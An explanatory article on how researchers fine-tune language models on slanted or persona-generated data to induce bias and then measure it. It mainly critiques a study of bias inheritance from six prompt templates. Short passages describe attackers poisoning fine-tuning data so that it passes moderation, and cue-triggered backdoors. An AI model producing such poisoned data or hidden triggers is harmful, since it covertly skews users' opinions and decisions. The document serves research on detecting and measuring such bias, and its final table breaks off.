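# Inducing and measuring bias through fine-tuning data in large language models

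## How a prompt becomes training data, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (roughly a word or part of one) in a text and writes by choosing tokens one after another. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Further training is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the model, or who pays for a company's fine-tuning service, can do it with a few hundred or a few thousand examples of their own. Fine-tuning is an ordinary commercial tool. A bank might use it to make a model write in the bank's house style.

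Fine-tuning can also make a model biased, and several research groups have done this deliberately, to study it. They prompt a model to write slanted examples, fine-tune a model on them, and measure what changed. They repeatedly ask how much the framing of the examples matters. Framing covers whether the model wrote in an assigned persona, whether it described one person or chose between two, the tone of the text, and the instruction that precedes the text during training.

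### Raising the probability of an answer

Supervised fine-tuning works on pairs of a prompt and an answer. For every pair, the training program computes the probability that the model currently gives to that answer after that prompt. It then nudges the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the probability goes up. If $x$ stands for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the answer, the quantity to raise is

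$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

This sum has no term for truth or fairness, so training on a slanted answer is the same operation as training on a sound one. Any wider change in behaviour is a side effect of changing weights that the model also uses for everything else.

The training loss is summed over the answer's tokens only. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) fine-tuned models to judge factual claims in this way, so only the tokens of the verdict contributed to the loss. This training makes the answer more likely given the prompt, but does not train the model to produce the prompt itself.

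Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their rank and $\alpha$ scales the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 addition has only 65,536 entries to train.

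### From a prompt to a biased model

The following example, with invented numbers, shows the usual procedure. Suppose a hypothetical team wants to know whether a model can learn a preference for people who grew up in the countryside.

The team starts with a generation prompt, the instruction that makes a model write training examples: "Write a short reference for Ruth, a bookkeeper who grew up on a farm. Show how her upbringing made her reliable." The model writes a paragraph about early mornings, animals that cannot wait, and nine years of accounts closed on time. The team repeats this with other names and trades until it has 200 references.

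Next, the team has to choose the training prompt, the text that precedes each reference in the training set. Keeping the generation prompt would train the model to praise a farm upbringing when told to, which it could already do. If the team cuts the second sentence of that prompt, the same reference answers a neutral request, and training raises the probability of praise that nobody requested. The team could also drop the prompt and train on the reference alone.

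A more drastic change turns the reference into material for another task. The training prompt becomes "What is this person's trade?" followed by the reference, and the answer is the single word "bookkeeper". If only the answer counts in training, the model reads the praise but no longer practises writing it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) devised six prompt templates for producing biased text. To study gender, they placed model-written biographies inside this kind of question about professions. To study culture, they kept the generation prompt in front of the answer, so their gender and culture results differ in training format as well as subject.

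The team then mixes its 200 references with 800 that people wrote and trains the model on all 1,000. The bias ratio, γ, is the share of deliberately biased synthetic examples in the training set, here 200/1,000, or 20%. Li and colleagues used ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The ratio is based on where the examples came from, so a bland synthetic biography counts as much as a crude stereotype.

Finally, the team gives the same test prompts to the fine-tuned model and to the base model, which is the model before this round of training. One prompt is "Two equally qualified bookkeepers have applied. One grew up in a city, the other on a farm. Whom should we hire?" Each model answers 100 times, with the order of the applicants swapped half the time. The base model picks the farm-raised applicant 52 times, and the fine-tuned model does so 71 times.

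### Where framing enters

Framing is how a text presents its content. It can vary at four places in the procedure above, and studies differ in which of these they change.

The generation prompt is the most obvious. It can give the model a persona (a nationality, an age, a profession, a name), or it can describe two people and ask the model to choose between them. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had a model answer economics questions as an economist whose framework emphasises market efficiency, and told it not to mention parties or politicians. They then trained on only the questions and answers, so the persona influenced the training data without being stated in it.

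The wording of the training text can also introduce framing. De Lima and colleagues took plain claims, such as that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, and had a model restate them in several styles, one of which begins "It is widely acknowledged that". Graham and colleagues similarly rewrote food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine while keeping it accurate.

The training prompt matters because the model learns to give the answer in response to it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers add an instruction to the training examples that requests a trait they do not want, then remove the instruction at test time. The trait then shows up much less, and one suggested reason is that the model may have learned to express it only when a contextual trigger is present. Similarly, if the training prompt keeps the instruction "Show how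 her upbringing made her reliable", the model might learn to give such praise only when asked.

Whether a test detects a bias can also depend on the test prompt. A preference for farm-raised applicants might appear when the question mentions farms but not when it gives only names. In the extreme case, a learned behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. Researchers call this a backdoor, and a test without the cue will not detect it.

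### What the word "bias" covers

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, use "bias" for any systematic statistical tendency and state that they attach no blame to it. Roy (2025), in the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, defines it more narrowly as systematic deviations that disadvantage or privilege groups, viewpoints or outcomes relative to a moral baseline. Roy's definition is closer to everyday speech, but it requires a baseline, and no experiment can establish one for a question like the right level of corporate tax. The neutral sense, a systematic tendency in a model's outputs to favour a group, a position or a kind of claim, suits these experiments better. In this sense, a measured change in bias does not by itself show whether the model got worse.

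The experiments look at rather different tendencies under this one name.

- **Unequal treatment of groups** means different decisions about comparable people, for instance a lower recommended salary for women.
- **Stereotyped description** concerns how a model portrays someone. Li and colleagues counted negative adjectives in stories about characters with Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish names. A model could hire Ruth more often and still write about her as a simple soul.
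- **Political leaning** is a tendency towards one side's answers. Both Chen and colleagues and Graham and colleagues place it on a left–right axis drawn from American politics.
- **Readiness to accept false claims** need not favour any group or party. It is a lean towards "yes, that's true" where the evidence points to no.

Researchers have four basic ways to detect these tendencies. With multiple-choice questions, they count how often the model picks each option. With open questions, a judge model (a language model used to grade answers) scores the written responses. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label each one left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1) and took the average. In decision tasks, the model has to act. Li and colleagues gave it eight names with similar qualifications and had it choose one to hire, 60 times per profession. Finally, researchers can measure answer probabilities where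 these are available, as De Lima and colleagues did for the verdicts "SUPPORTS" and "REFUTES". This lets them see a tendency grow before it is strong enough to change the chosen answer.

### Bias shift and the control fine-tune

Models are not neutral to begin with, so a fine-tuned model's score means little by itself. The usual measure is the bias shift:

$$\text{shift} = S(\text{fine-tuned model}) - S(\text{base model}),$$

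with both scores $S$ taken on the same test prompts. For the farm example that is 71 − 52 = 19 percentage points. On the scale of Chen and colleagues, where scores run from −1 to +1, a shift can be anything from −2 to +2, and a positive shift is a move to the right. (In Graham and colleagues' results the signs are the other way round: negative means rightward.) A shift gives the direction and length of a move and leaves out where the model ended up. A rightward shift may take a left-leaning model to the middle.

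The shift from the base model also includes changes that training causes without any slanted examples. De Lima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on claims paired with their correct verdicts. Before training, the average probability it gave to "SUPPORTS" on false claims was 0.558. After 15,000 examples it was 0.515, and after 200,000 it was 0.750. On the same data, the average for Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 0.785 to 0.011. Someone who had added a few slanted examples to either training set and looked only at the shift from the base model would have wrongly attributed the whole shift to those examples.

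A similar effect appears with political bias. Graham and colleagues trained separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same economics questions, and even the balanced model ended up to the right of the base model. They infer that even balanced economics has right-coded implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. That may be right, but it is also possible that almost any narrow fine-tuning reduces a base model's leftward lean somewhat. Under either explanation, part of the right-trained model's shift may have little to do with the right-wing content of its training data.

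The slanted model is therefore compared with a control fine-tune, another model trained in the same way on neutral or balanced data. De Lima and colleagues use an ordinarily fine-tuned model as their baseline for this reason. Suppose the farm team trains a control on 1,000 references that mention upbringing in passing but attach no significance to it, and this model picks the farm-raised applicant 60 times in 100. Then the slant accounts for 11 of the 19 points, and training on references of any kind accounts for the other 8.

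Comparing a slanted dataset with a control rules out only the factors they share. The runs with γ = 0 in Li and colleagues' experiments serve as a control, but their data are entirely human-written, so a difference from those runs could come from the slant or from the presence of machine-written text. Using a neutral generation prompt, which Li and colleagues also tried for gender, helps separate these two effects.

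### Manipulation, accident and the effect on users

People can bias a model through fine-tuning deliberately or by accident. Chen and colleagues distinguish malicious actors who poison training data from annotators who let their own politics into the answers they write. Graham and colleagues draw a similar line between a practitioner who trains a model for a narrow job and unknowingly releases it with an ideology, and an attacker who writes innocent-looking data to produce that ideology. All the datasets in their study passed OpenAI's moderation screening for fine-tuning, so a similar filter would have stopped neither the practitioner nor the attacker. Anyone who tests the model outside the training topic can find an accidental bias, but an attacker can hide a bias so that it appears only in response to a cue.

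*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a biased model changes users' opinions, with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats from the United States. Each participant talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, without being told that it might be slanted. In one task, they gave their opinion on obscure political topics before and after the conversation. Some of these were topics that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On these topics, compared with the neutral model, the conservative model moved Democrats towards support (a regression coefficient of 0.98, or roughly 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative change), and the liberal model moved Republicans away from it (−0.79). On topics that liberals favour, the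 neutral model shifted both parties leftward, and the liberal model had no detectable effect beyond that.

In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing funds among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative model moved, on average, 5.7 percentage points of the budget out of education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal model added 5.0 points to education and took 6.6 from public safety. Only 54% of those with a slanted model recognised the slant. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it reduced the model's influence, although their sample was small for that comparison.

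The result has limits as evidence about fine-tuning. Fisher and colleagues did not train the model. They biased it with a hidden prefix on each message that included explicit instructions on the topics at hand, which is a strong manipulation. They measured opinions immediately after conversations that averaged five messages. Their neutral model also took positions far less often than the others. On a standard political questionnaire, it declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative model and none for the liberal one. Some of the gap between groups may therefore reflect whether the model expressed opinions at all, but that cannot explain why the two slanted models pushed people in opposite directions.

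The conversations also hint at how the models may have influenced participants. By an automated count, all three versions used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they differed significantly in which aspects of the budget they stressed. The conservative model emphasized security and safety, while the liberal one emphasized fairness and equality.

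## Six prompt templates for biased biographies and survey answers

Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of framing by using six types of generation prompt while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. They used the prompts to generate short biographies, to study gender bias, and answers to opinion surveys, to study cultural bias. They were mainly concerned with bias introduced by accident. Developers who run short of human-written text often have a model write more, and a model trained on its own output may learn its own biases a second time, which Li and colleagues call bias inheritance. In their main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the synthetic examples and was then fine-tuned on them.

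Each of the six prompts identifies someone by gender, age, culture or name and leaves the model to fill in the rest. None contains an instruction to flatter or belittle anyone. A slant in the resulting data can therefore come from the prompt's wording or from the model's existing assumptions.

### Why there are six types and not eight

Li and colleagues classify prompts in three ways. A contextual prompt describes one person or gives the model one persona, while a contrastive prompt presents two people and makes the model choose between them. Either kind can mention a single characteristic, such as gender, or an intersection of several, such as age, gender and culture. The mention can be explicit ("female", "Chinese culture") or implicit, which in this study means that the prompt gives only a name.

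Three two-way distinctions would normally produce eight combinations, but there are only six here because a name rarely signals just one thing. "Layla" suggests both a woman and an Arabic-speaking family, so a prompt that uses a name is intersectional even if its writer didn't intend it. The single and intersectional versions of the implicit prompt therefore merge into one contextual template and one contrastive template.

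This reasoning holds for names but not for implicit cues in general. "A dentist who has just come back from maternity leave" hints at gender but not culture. Li and colleagues could have filled all eight cells with cues like this.

With the slots filled in for a few invented people, the prompts look like this:

| Type | Prompt for a biography | Text placed before a survey question |
|---|---|---|
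| Neutral | Write a 100 words biography of a dentist. | (none) |
| Contextual, single, explicit | Write a 100 words biography of a female dentist. | You are a person influenced by Chinese culture responding to the following question. |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | Write a 100 words biography of a 50-year-old woman influenced by Chinese culture. | You are a 50-year-old woman influenced by Chinese culture responding to the following question. |
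| Contextual, implicit | Write a 100 words biography about a person whose name is Layla. | Your name is Layla responding to the following question. |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are dentists in the same dental clinic. Write a 100 words biography of the outstanding one. | Person A is influenced by Chinese culture. Person B is influenced by Portuguese culture. |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | A 30-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture and a 60-year-old woman influenced by Chinese culture are dentists in the same dental clinic. Write a 100 words biography of the outstanding one. | Person A is a 30-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture. Person B is a 60-year-old woman influenced by Chinese culture. |
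| Contrastive, implicit | Layla and Tiago are dentists in the same dental clinic. Write a 100 words biography of the outstanding one. | The name of Person A is Layla, and the name of Person B is Tiago. |

Some of the names identify a culture better than others. Li and colleagues took ten male and ten female names for each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish) from websites that list popular names. If one ignores accents, ten of the twenty Portuguese names are also on the Spanish lists, including Ana, Isabel, Carlos and Pedro. "Juan" is on both the Spanish male list and the Chinese female list. Because a name like "Pedro" doesn't indicate which of the two cultures was intended, the name prompts are poorly suited to distinguishing Portuguese from Spanish.

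A different weakness of the intersectional prompts is that they provide few examples of each pairing. Seven ages (20 to 80, in steps of ten), two genders and four cultures make 56 possible people and 3,136 ordered pairs, but the whole cultural training set has only 2,833 examples. The word "woman" appears many times during training, while the same pairing will hardly ever appear twice. If the model learns anything from these pairs, it must be a general tendency rather than a stereotype about one combination.

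### Biographies that hide their prompt

The human-written biographies come from BiasinBios, a dataset of 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected for *Bias in Bios* from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2018. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, removed the opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. Li and colleagues kept six occupations (architect, dentist, nurse, painter, professor and software engineer) and drew 600 biographies for each, half of men and half of women.

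They call this material unbiased, and it does contain equal numbers of men and women. But De-Arteaga and colleagues built the dataset to demonstrate a bias. Their classifiers recognised men and women in the same occupation at different rates, and this gap correlated with the occupation's gender imbalance. Much of the gap remained after they deleted first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr". The biographies of men and women in the same job evidently differ in other ways too, and equal numbers do not remove those differences. The training set with no synthetic text is therefore better described as balanced than as unbiased.

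The training data does not include the prompts used to generate the synthetic biographies, because each biography serves only as material for the question about professions. For the contrastive prompts, this removes most of the comparison. Suppose a prompt describes a male and a female dentist at one clinic and the model writes about the woman. The training example then contains her biography and the answer "dentist", but probably doesn't mention the man.

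The framing remains visible in the choice of whom to write about and in the tone. The tone differs because the contrastive prompts call for a biography of "the outstanding one", while the contextual prompts contain no such praise. If contrastive biographies affect a model more strongly, this design cannot show whether the cause is the selection of people, the extra praise or some leftover mention of the rival.

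Two of the contextual templates, the one with age, gender and culture and the one with a name, mention no profession, yet every training example needs a profession as its label. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues illustrate the intersectional type with a prompt about a professor, so the printed template may be incomplete. If it is accurate, the jobs came from the model, and those biographies would be the most revealing in the study because they would show what work Llama associates with, say, a 70-year-old man of Arabic culture.

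The first sentence is deleted from the real biographies, but Li and colleagues describe no similar deletion for the synthetic ones. A model asked to write about a dentist will usually use the word "dentist", so the training example then contains the answer. A model fine-tuned on such examples could learn to look for a job title instead of weighing the evidence, and it would then do worse on real biographies for reasons that have little to do with gender.

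### One survey question in two forms

The survey questions come from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built from two international polls in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,203 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, it gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. Li and colleagues reduced those shares to one average answer and treated it as the truth.

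This follows *CultureLLM* (2024), which rewrote 50 World Values Survey questions as seed data for culture-specific models. *CultureLLM* notes that most national samples in that survey have 1,200 completed interviews, so a single label represents many people who disagreed with one another. Averaging their answers is reasonable on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, but it makes much less sense when the options are "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" and "not a moral issue", which have no obvious order.

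One question in the paper is how strongly the respondent agrees that making their parents proud has been a main goal in their life. In the contextual form, the prompt first describes the model as a person influenced by Spanish culture. The model then picks one of the four original options, from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree". If the model picks "Strongly agree" where the Spanish average is "Agree", it is off by one step on the scale, and anyone with the survey data can find the error.

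Li and colleagues also put the persona sentence before the human answers, because respondents from different cultures answered the same question differently. A real and a synthetic example can therefore have the same prompt and differ only in the answer. With a Spanish persona, the real example gives the average answer from Spanish respondents, and the synthetic one gives Llama's prediction of what such a person would choose. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the examples differ only through the model's mistakes about a culture.

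The comparison with survey data is harder to interpret when the persona has an age and a gender. GlobalOpinionQA has answer shares for each country but not for 20-year-old women, whose views may differ from the national average. A mismatch between the model's answers and the national shares could reflect a stereotype or a correct guess about young women.

In the contrastive form, the model reads that Person A is influenced by Spanish culture and Person B by Arabic culture. It must then choose who agrees more that making their parents proud has been a main goal, with the options "Person A agrees more", "Person B agrees more", "Both agree equally" and "Neither agree". The answer ranks the two groups, but "Person A agrees more" does not show whether A agrees strongly or only slightly. It also cannot be checked against human answers from the survey, because no respondent had to compare a Spaniard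 with an Arab. Li and colleagues compared Llama's answers with those of real people only for the three contextual types. The mismatch was larger for the Arabic and Chinese personas than for the Portuguese and Spanish ones.

A human answer constructed from the published shares would compare groups, while the prompt asks about two individuals. Suppose everyone in two groups either agrees or strongly agrees, with 60% strongly agreeing in group A and 40% in group B. Group A agrees more on average. If we draw one person at random from each group, the chance that A's person agrees more strongly is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, the chance that B's does is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and the chance that they give the same answer is 48%. "Both agree equally" is therefore the best guess about the two individuals, even though the groups differ. A model that learns to answer "Person A agrees more" learns to treat a modest difference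 between averages as a fact about particular people, which can fairly be called stereotyping.

The new options also make the synthetic examples look different from the real ones in the same training set. When Li and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of synthetic and human text, the contextual examples with an explicit persona were close to the human data, while most other types of generated text were separate from it. If the contrastive survey data have a larger effect, the cause may be the comparison or the unfamiliar format.

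### How much of the training set is synthetic

Li and colleagues write $D_o$ for the original human data, $D_a$ for the synthetic data and $D = D_o \cup D_a$ for the two together. The bias ratio is

$$\gamma = \frac{|D_a|}{|D|},$$

but turning it into a number of examples is harder than it should be. The gender experiments use 3,600 biographies. If that is the size of the whole training set, a ratio of 20% means 0.2 × 3,600 = 720 synthetic biographies and 2,880 real ones. If 3,600 is only the real part, the number of synthetic biographies is

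$$|D_a| = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,|D_o| = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 3{,}600 = 900,$$

and the training set grows to 4,500. At 50% the two readings are much further apart, with 1,800 synthetic biographies on one and 3,600 on the other.

The paper leaves unclear whether synthetic examples replaced some of the 3,600 real ones or were added to them. Li and colleagues call 3,600 the total training sample size, and in a larger experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini they report replacing half of 89,600 real biographies, which fits a fixed total. But 600 real biographies for each of six professions already make 3,600, and in an experiment with repeated rounds of training they mixed 3,600 real examples with synthetic ones.

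Raising γ changes more than the share of synthetic text, whether that text replaces human-written biographies or is added to them. If the total is fixed, raising γ to 50% halves the number of human-written biographies, so a drop in accuracy might come from losing good data. If the synthetic text is added, the human data stay the same, but the training run doubles from 10,800 to 21,600 examples over three passes through the data.

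### What the model assumed before anyone prompted it

Even when the prompt was neutral about gender, Llama wrote mostly about women in five of the six professions, including software engineer and professor, which men have traditionally dominated. Architect was the only profession for which it wrote mostly about men.

An earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labelled this prompt "Unbiased". "Neutral" is the better word, but it describes only the instruction. The resulting data have a strong gender imbalance, which must have come from the model because none of the prompts included an instruction to produce one.

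Li and colleagues suggest that unbalanced pre-training data are the cause. But they also believe that men dominate those data, so we would expect male software engineers. The later training that makes a model helpful and inclusive seems a more likely cause. They suggest this themselves for some GPT-4o-mini results, but did not test it on Llama.

The imbalance complicates the use of the neutral prompt as a control. The researchers can request male and female dentists equally often when the prompt specifies gender, but the neutral prompt leaves the gender to the model's output. The supposedly biased prompt can therefore produce the more balanced dataset, and a difference between the two fine-tuned models might come from the mention of gender or from the number of women in each dataset. Generating extra neutral biographies and keeping equal numbers of men and women would have removed this ambiguity.

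The contrastive prompts also leave the choice of person to the model, but they can exaggerate its preference. A prompt that asks for "the outstanding one" presupposes that one of the two dentists is better, so the model has to pick one even if it has almost no preference. The size of this effect depends on how the researchers sample the model's answers. If a model gives the woman a probability of 52%, sampling according to its probabilities produces about 52 biographies of her in every 100. Always taking the most likely continuation produces only biographies of her, so a preference of two points leaves no men in the training set.

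### Earlier work with personas

Assigning personas was an established technique by then, but researchers had mostly used it to measure models rather than to produce training data. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues gave survey questions to an Anthropic model and added "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Without the added sentence, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the sentence named Russia, the probability rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen that answer. The model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, while 42.1% of Russian respondents had chosen it.

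This bears on whether such prompts create bias or reveal it. The model must already have had a picture of Russians, but that picture appeared in its answers only when it was given the persona. Training data made from the persona answers would have contained a caricature that the same model did not produce by default. Li and colleagues' contextual survey prompts work in much the same way, so their data probably contain similar exaggerations, even where Llama's default answer would have been mild.

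Later studies made the personas more detailed. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), the model had to answer 30 World Values Survey questions as a respondent with specified demographics. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with 44 questions per culture. Its personas come from the records of people who actually answered the survey questions, rather than being assembled from a list of ages, genders and cultures.

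The closest precedent for the contrastive prompts is *Ask LLMs Directly, "What shapes your bias?"* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2024), which gave five models personas and had them choose between two groups, such as old and young people, or answer "unknown". In many of the questions, the context did not contain enough information to decide, so "unknown" was the correct answer and any other choice counted as evidence of bias. The survey options of Li and colleagues include "Both agree equally" and "Neither agree" but nothing equivalent to "unknown", so no option lets a model decline to guess about two strangers based on their cultures.

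Shin and colleagues also ran every model without a persona and measured how much each persona changed its scores. Li and colleagues' neutral prompt is a rough equivalent for biographies, but they have none for the survey questions, where every synthetic answer comes from a persona or a comparison. Their cultural data therefore cannot be used to separate how Llama portrays Spanish or Arabic respondents from the answers it would have given without a persona or comparison.

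## What models learned from the six templates

Li and colleagues tested the fine-tuned Llama models for bias inheritance, which they define as the propagation and amplification of biases from potentially biased training data. The term suggests that the trained model takes on the slant of its data. Most of their tests measure only whether the model's behaviour changed, and the change does not always go in the direction of the slant. They published most results as plots without printed values, so readers can only estimate the size of the changes from the scales.

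### Recognising professions

Li and colleagues asked the models trained on biographies to identify the person's job in 1,800 real biographies from a separate test set. There were 300 biographies for each of the six professions, and half were about women. Adding synthetic data raised accuracy on men and lowered it on women for every template and bias ratio. Contrastive templates lowered accuracy on women more than contextual ones did. The most harmful templates were the contrastive explicit ones, which state the gender of two rivals, and the contextual implicit one, which gives only one person's name.

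These effects are small. Accuracy on men stayed between about 80% and 82%, and accuracy on women between about 84.5% and 87%. Each figure is based on 900 biographies, so a drop of 2.5 points means the model got the professions of about 22 more women wrong. The models recognised women's professions better than men's from the start, so a rise for men and a fall for women brought the two groups' accuracy closer together. Li and colleagues describe their gender results as a widening gap, which fits the salary results but not the accuracy results.

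The statistics are also less reassuring than they look. Li and colleagues report t-tests with p-values of about 8 in a million for the change in men's accuracy and less than one in a billion for women's. They don't explain what counted as one observation or mention any repeated training runs. If each observation was one combination of template and ratio, they were all compared with the same model, the one trained only on real biographies. If that model happened by chance to be slightly more accurate for women and slightly less accurate for men than usual, every other model would look better on men and worse on women, regardless of template, and the p-values would still be tiny. A few more runs of the comparison model would have ruled this out. They report no test of the differences between templates, so the ranking of the templates is more tentative than the overall shift.

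Li and colleagues suggest that the ranking arises because contrastive explicit data reinforce group differences directly, while contextual implicit data work "subtly yet persistently". But they attribute the small effect of contrastive implicit data on the salary gap to subtle cues obscuring the differences between groups. They therefore use subtlety to explain both a strong effect and a weak one, which makes it hard to see what result could have counted against the explanation. It is also unclear how the comparison could act directly when the training examples leave out the generation prompt and usually contain only the winner's biography.

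The contextual implicit template might do harm simply because, as printed, it mentions no profession, so some of its biographies may have job labels that fit poorly. However, the contextual template with age, gender and culture also omits the profession, and it is not among the worst.

### Salaries and hiring

In the salary test, the model read a real biography and recommended an annual salary in dollars. Li and colleagues sampled 60 biographies, with equal numbers of men and women. After training on synthetic data, the average salary rose for both groups, but more for men, and these changes were much larger than the changes in accuracy. Across all templates and ratios, the average was between about $115,000 and $135,000 for men and between about $100,000 and $115,000 for women.

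The gap may have widened partly because salaries rose overall. If a model raises every salary by 15%, averages of $115,000 and $100,000 become $132,250 and $115,000, and the gap grows by $2,250. Li and colleagues compare salaries in dollars, but comparing ratios would show how much unequal treatment remains after accounting for the overall rise.

The gap did not widen consistently with the contrastive implicit template, in which the model chooses between two names. Same-gender pairs may explain this. If Li and colleagues drew both names at random from their lists, about half of the pairs consisted of two men or two women, and the model could not choose between genders in those pairs.

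For hiring, the model chose among eight names, one man and one woman from each of four cultures, so an unbiased model would pick each group 12.5% of the time. After training on the gender data, Llama chose Spanish men, Spanish women and Portuguese men more often with every template and ratio, and it chose Arabic men and women less often in almost every case. The increase was larger for Spanish men than for Spanish women. With 360 choices per model, chance can move a group's share by about three percentage points either way, so small differences between neighbouring bars mean little.

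The bias ratio at which Spanish men have an advantage is also uncertain. Li and colleagues put it at 20% and 50% in the 2025 version of their paper, but mainly at 5% and 10% in an otherwise almost identical sentence in the 2026 version.

Data meant to vary gender also changed how the model treated cultures. Li and colleagues infer that biases intersect and reinforce one another. That may be so, but the names in the biographies could also be responsible. If Llama often chose Spanish names when writing about professionals such as dentists, fine-tuning on those biographies would have trained it to associate the names with professional success. Counting the names in the synthetic biographies would test this explanation.

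The neutral prompt produced larger disparities in hiring than any of the six slanted templates. Li and colleagues attribute this to the gender imbalance in its output. This is probably the study's most practical finding for anyone generating training data, because "Write a 100 words biography of a dentist" is the prompt a developer with no interest in bias would use.

### Offensive and biased text in four languages

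Li and colleagues tested the models trained on survey answers on 16 existing datasets with 16,980 texts, mostly social media posts and comments in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. The models had to decide, for instance, whether a tweet was spam or whether a comment was insulting. They were scored with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. An answer's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the relevant cases it finds.

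They divided the datasets into two groups. Nine concerned tasks only loosely related to bias, such as detecting spam, vulgarity and hate speech. A bias ratio of 10% or 20% generally improved scores on these for all four cultures, and even 50% helped for Spanish. The other seven concerned bias more directly, for example homophobia, misogyny and social bias in dialogue. Scores on these fell even at low ratios and kept falling as the ratio rose.

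Li and colleagues' explanation is roughly that a modest amount of extra data helps the model generalise and pick up cultural nuances, which is useful for many kinds of text. But the same data also contain generalisations about groups. A model trained to answer "Person A agrees more" based on someone's culture may treat such judgements as normal and then fail to flag them in a tweet. The benefit of the extra training can outweigh this harm in spam detection, which does not depend on noticing stereotypes.

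This is plausible, but the division of the datasets does not support it very well. The loosely related group includes a Spanish dataset for identifying misogyny and another about hatred of immigrants and women, while the directly related group includes two datasets about insults. For Chinese, the comparison uses only one spam dataset and one dataset about bias, which differ in much more than their relation to bias.

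The scores are also low, ranging from about 51 to 56 on the loosely related tasks and from about 40 to 53 on the others. For any one culture, they vary by at most about four points across all templates and ratios. Random guessing on a yes-or-no task gives a macro-F1 of about 50 when half of the texts are offensive and about 40 when a tenth of them are. A model this close to guessing can gain or lose a few points by answering "yes" slightly more often, without getting better or worse at telling a stereotype from an ordinary remark. Separate figures for missed cases and false alarms would show whether the model's ability changed or only how often it answered "yes".

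In the story-writing test, the share of negative adjectives rose for characters with Arabic names at ratios of 20% and 50%, and fell for Spanish names at every ratio. In Li and colleagues' significance tests, the evidence was much stronger for the fall for Spanish names (p ≈ 10⁻⁷) than for the change for Arabic names (p = 0.044). So the clearest effect in the stories was an improvement, although they list story writing among the tasks that bias inheritance harms. The model was also more willing to hire people with Spanish names and less willing to hire people with Arabic names.

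### Five rounds of training

A model that writes training data for its successor could in principle make a small bias grow. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the gender experiment five times. In each round they drew 3,600 real biographies and mixed them with synthetic ones from the neutral prompt at a ratio of 50%.

Recommended salaries for men rose over the rounds while those for women fell. A general rise in salaries cannot produce that pattern, so this is better evidence of unequal treatment than the single-round result. The changes were modest. Men's averages stayed between about $121,000 and $125,000 and women's between about $102,000 and $104,000, so the gap grew by roughly $6,000 at most. Over the rounds, the model also chose Arabic candidates less often and Spanish candidates more often, although the Spanish trend falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p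 = 0.0506). The model's accuracy at recognising professions eventually fell for men as well as women, by about three points at most.

Li and colleagues conclude that bias accumulates and finally spreads to the majority group, but the fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with bias. Models often get worse when people train them repeatedly on model-written text, which researchers call model collapse, because rare words and unusual cases gradually disappear from the text.

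Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tried to separate the two processes with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 27,752 biographies from the same collection. They first trained it on the human biographies and then for five rounds on its own. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In another, it saw three real examples and wrote a new one. They measured the gender gap by taking the difference between the model's success rates on men and women in each profession, squaring it and averaging over professions. For general ability they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores 25%. The results when each round continued from the previous round's model were these:

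| Round | Gender gap, continued openings | MMLU (%) | Gender gap, imitated examples | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
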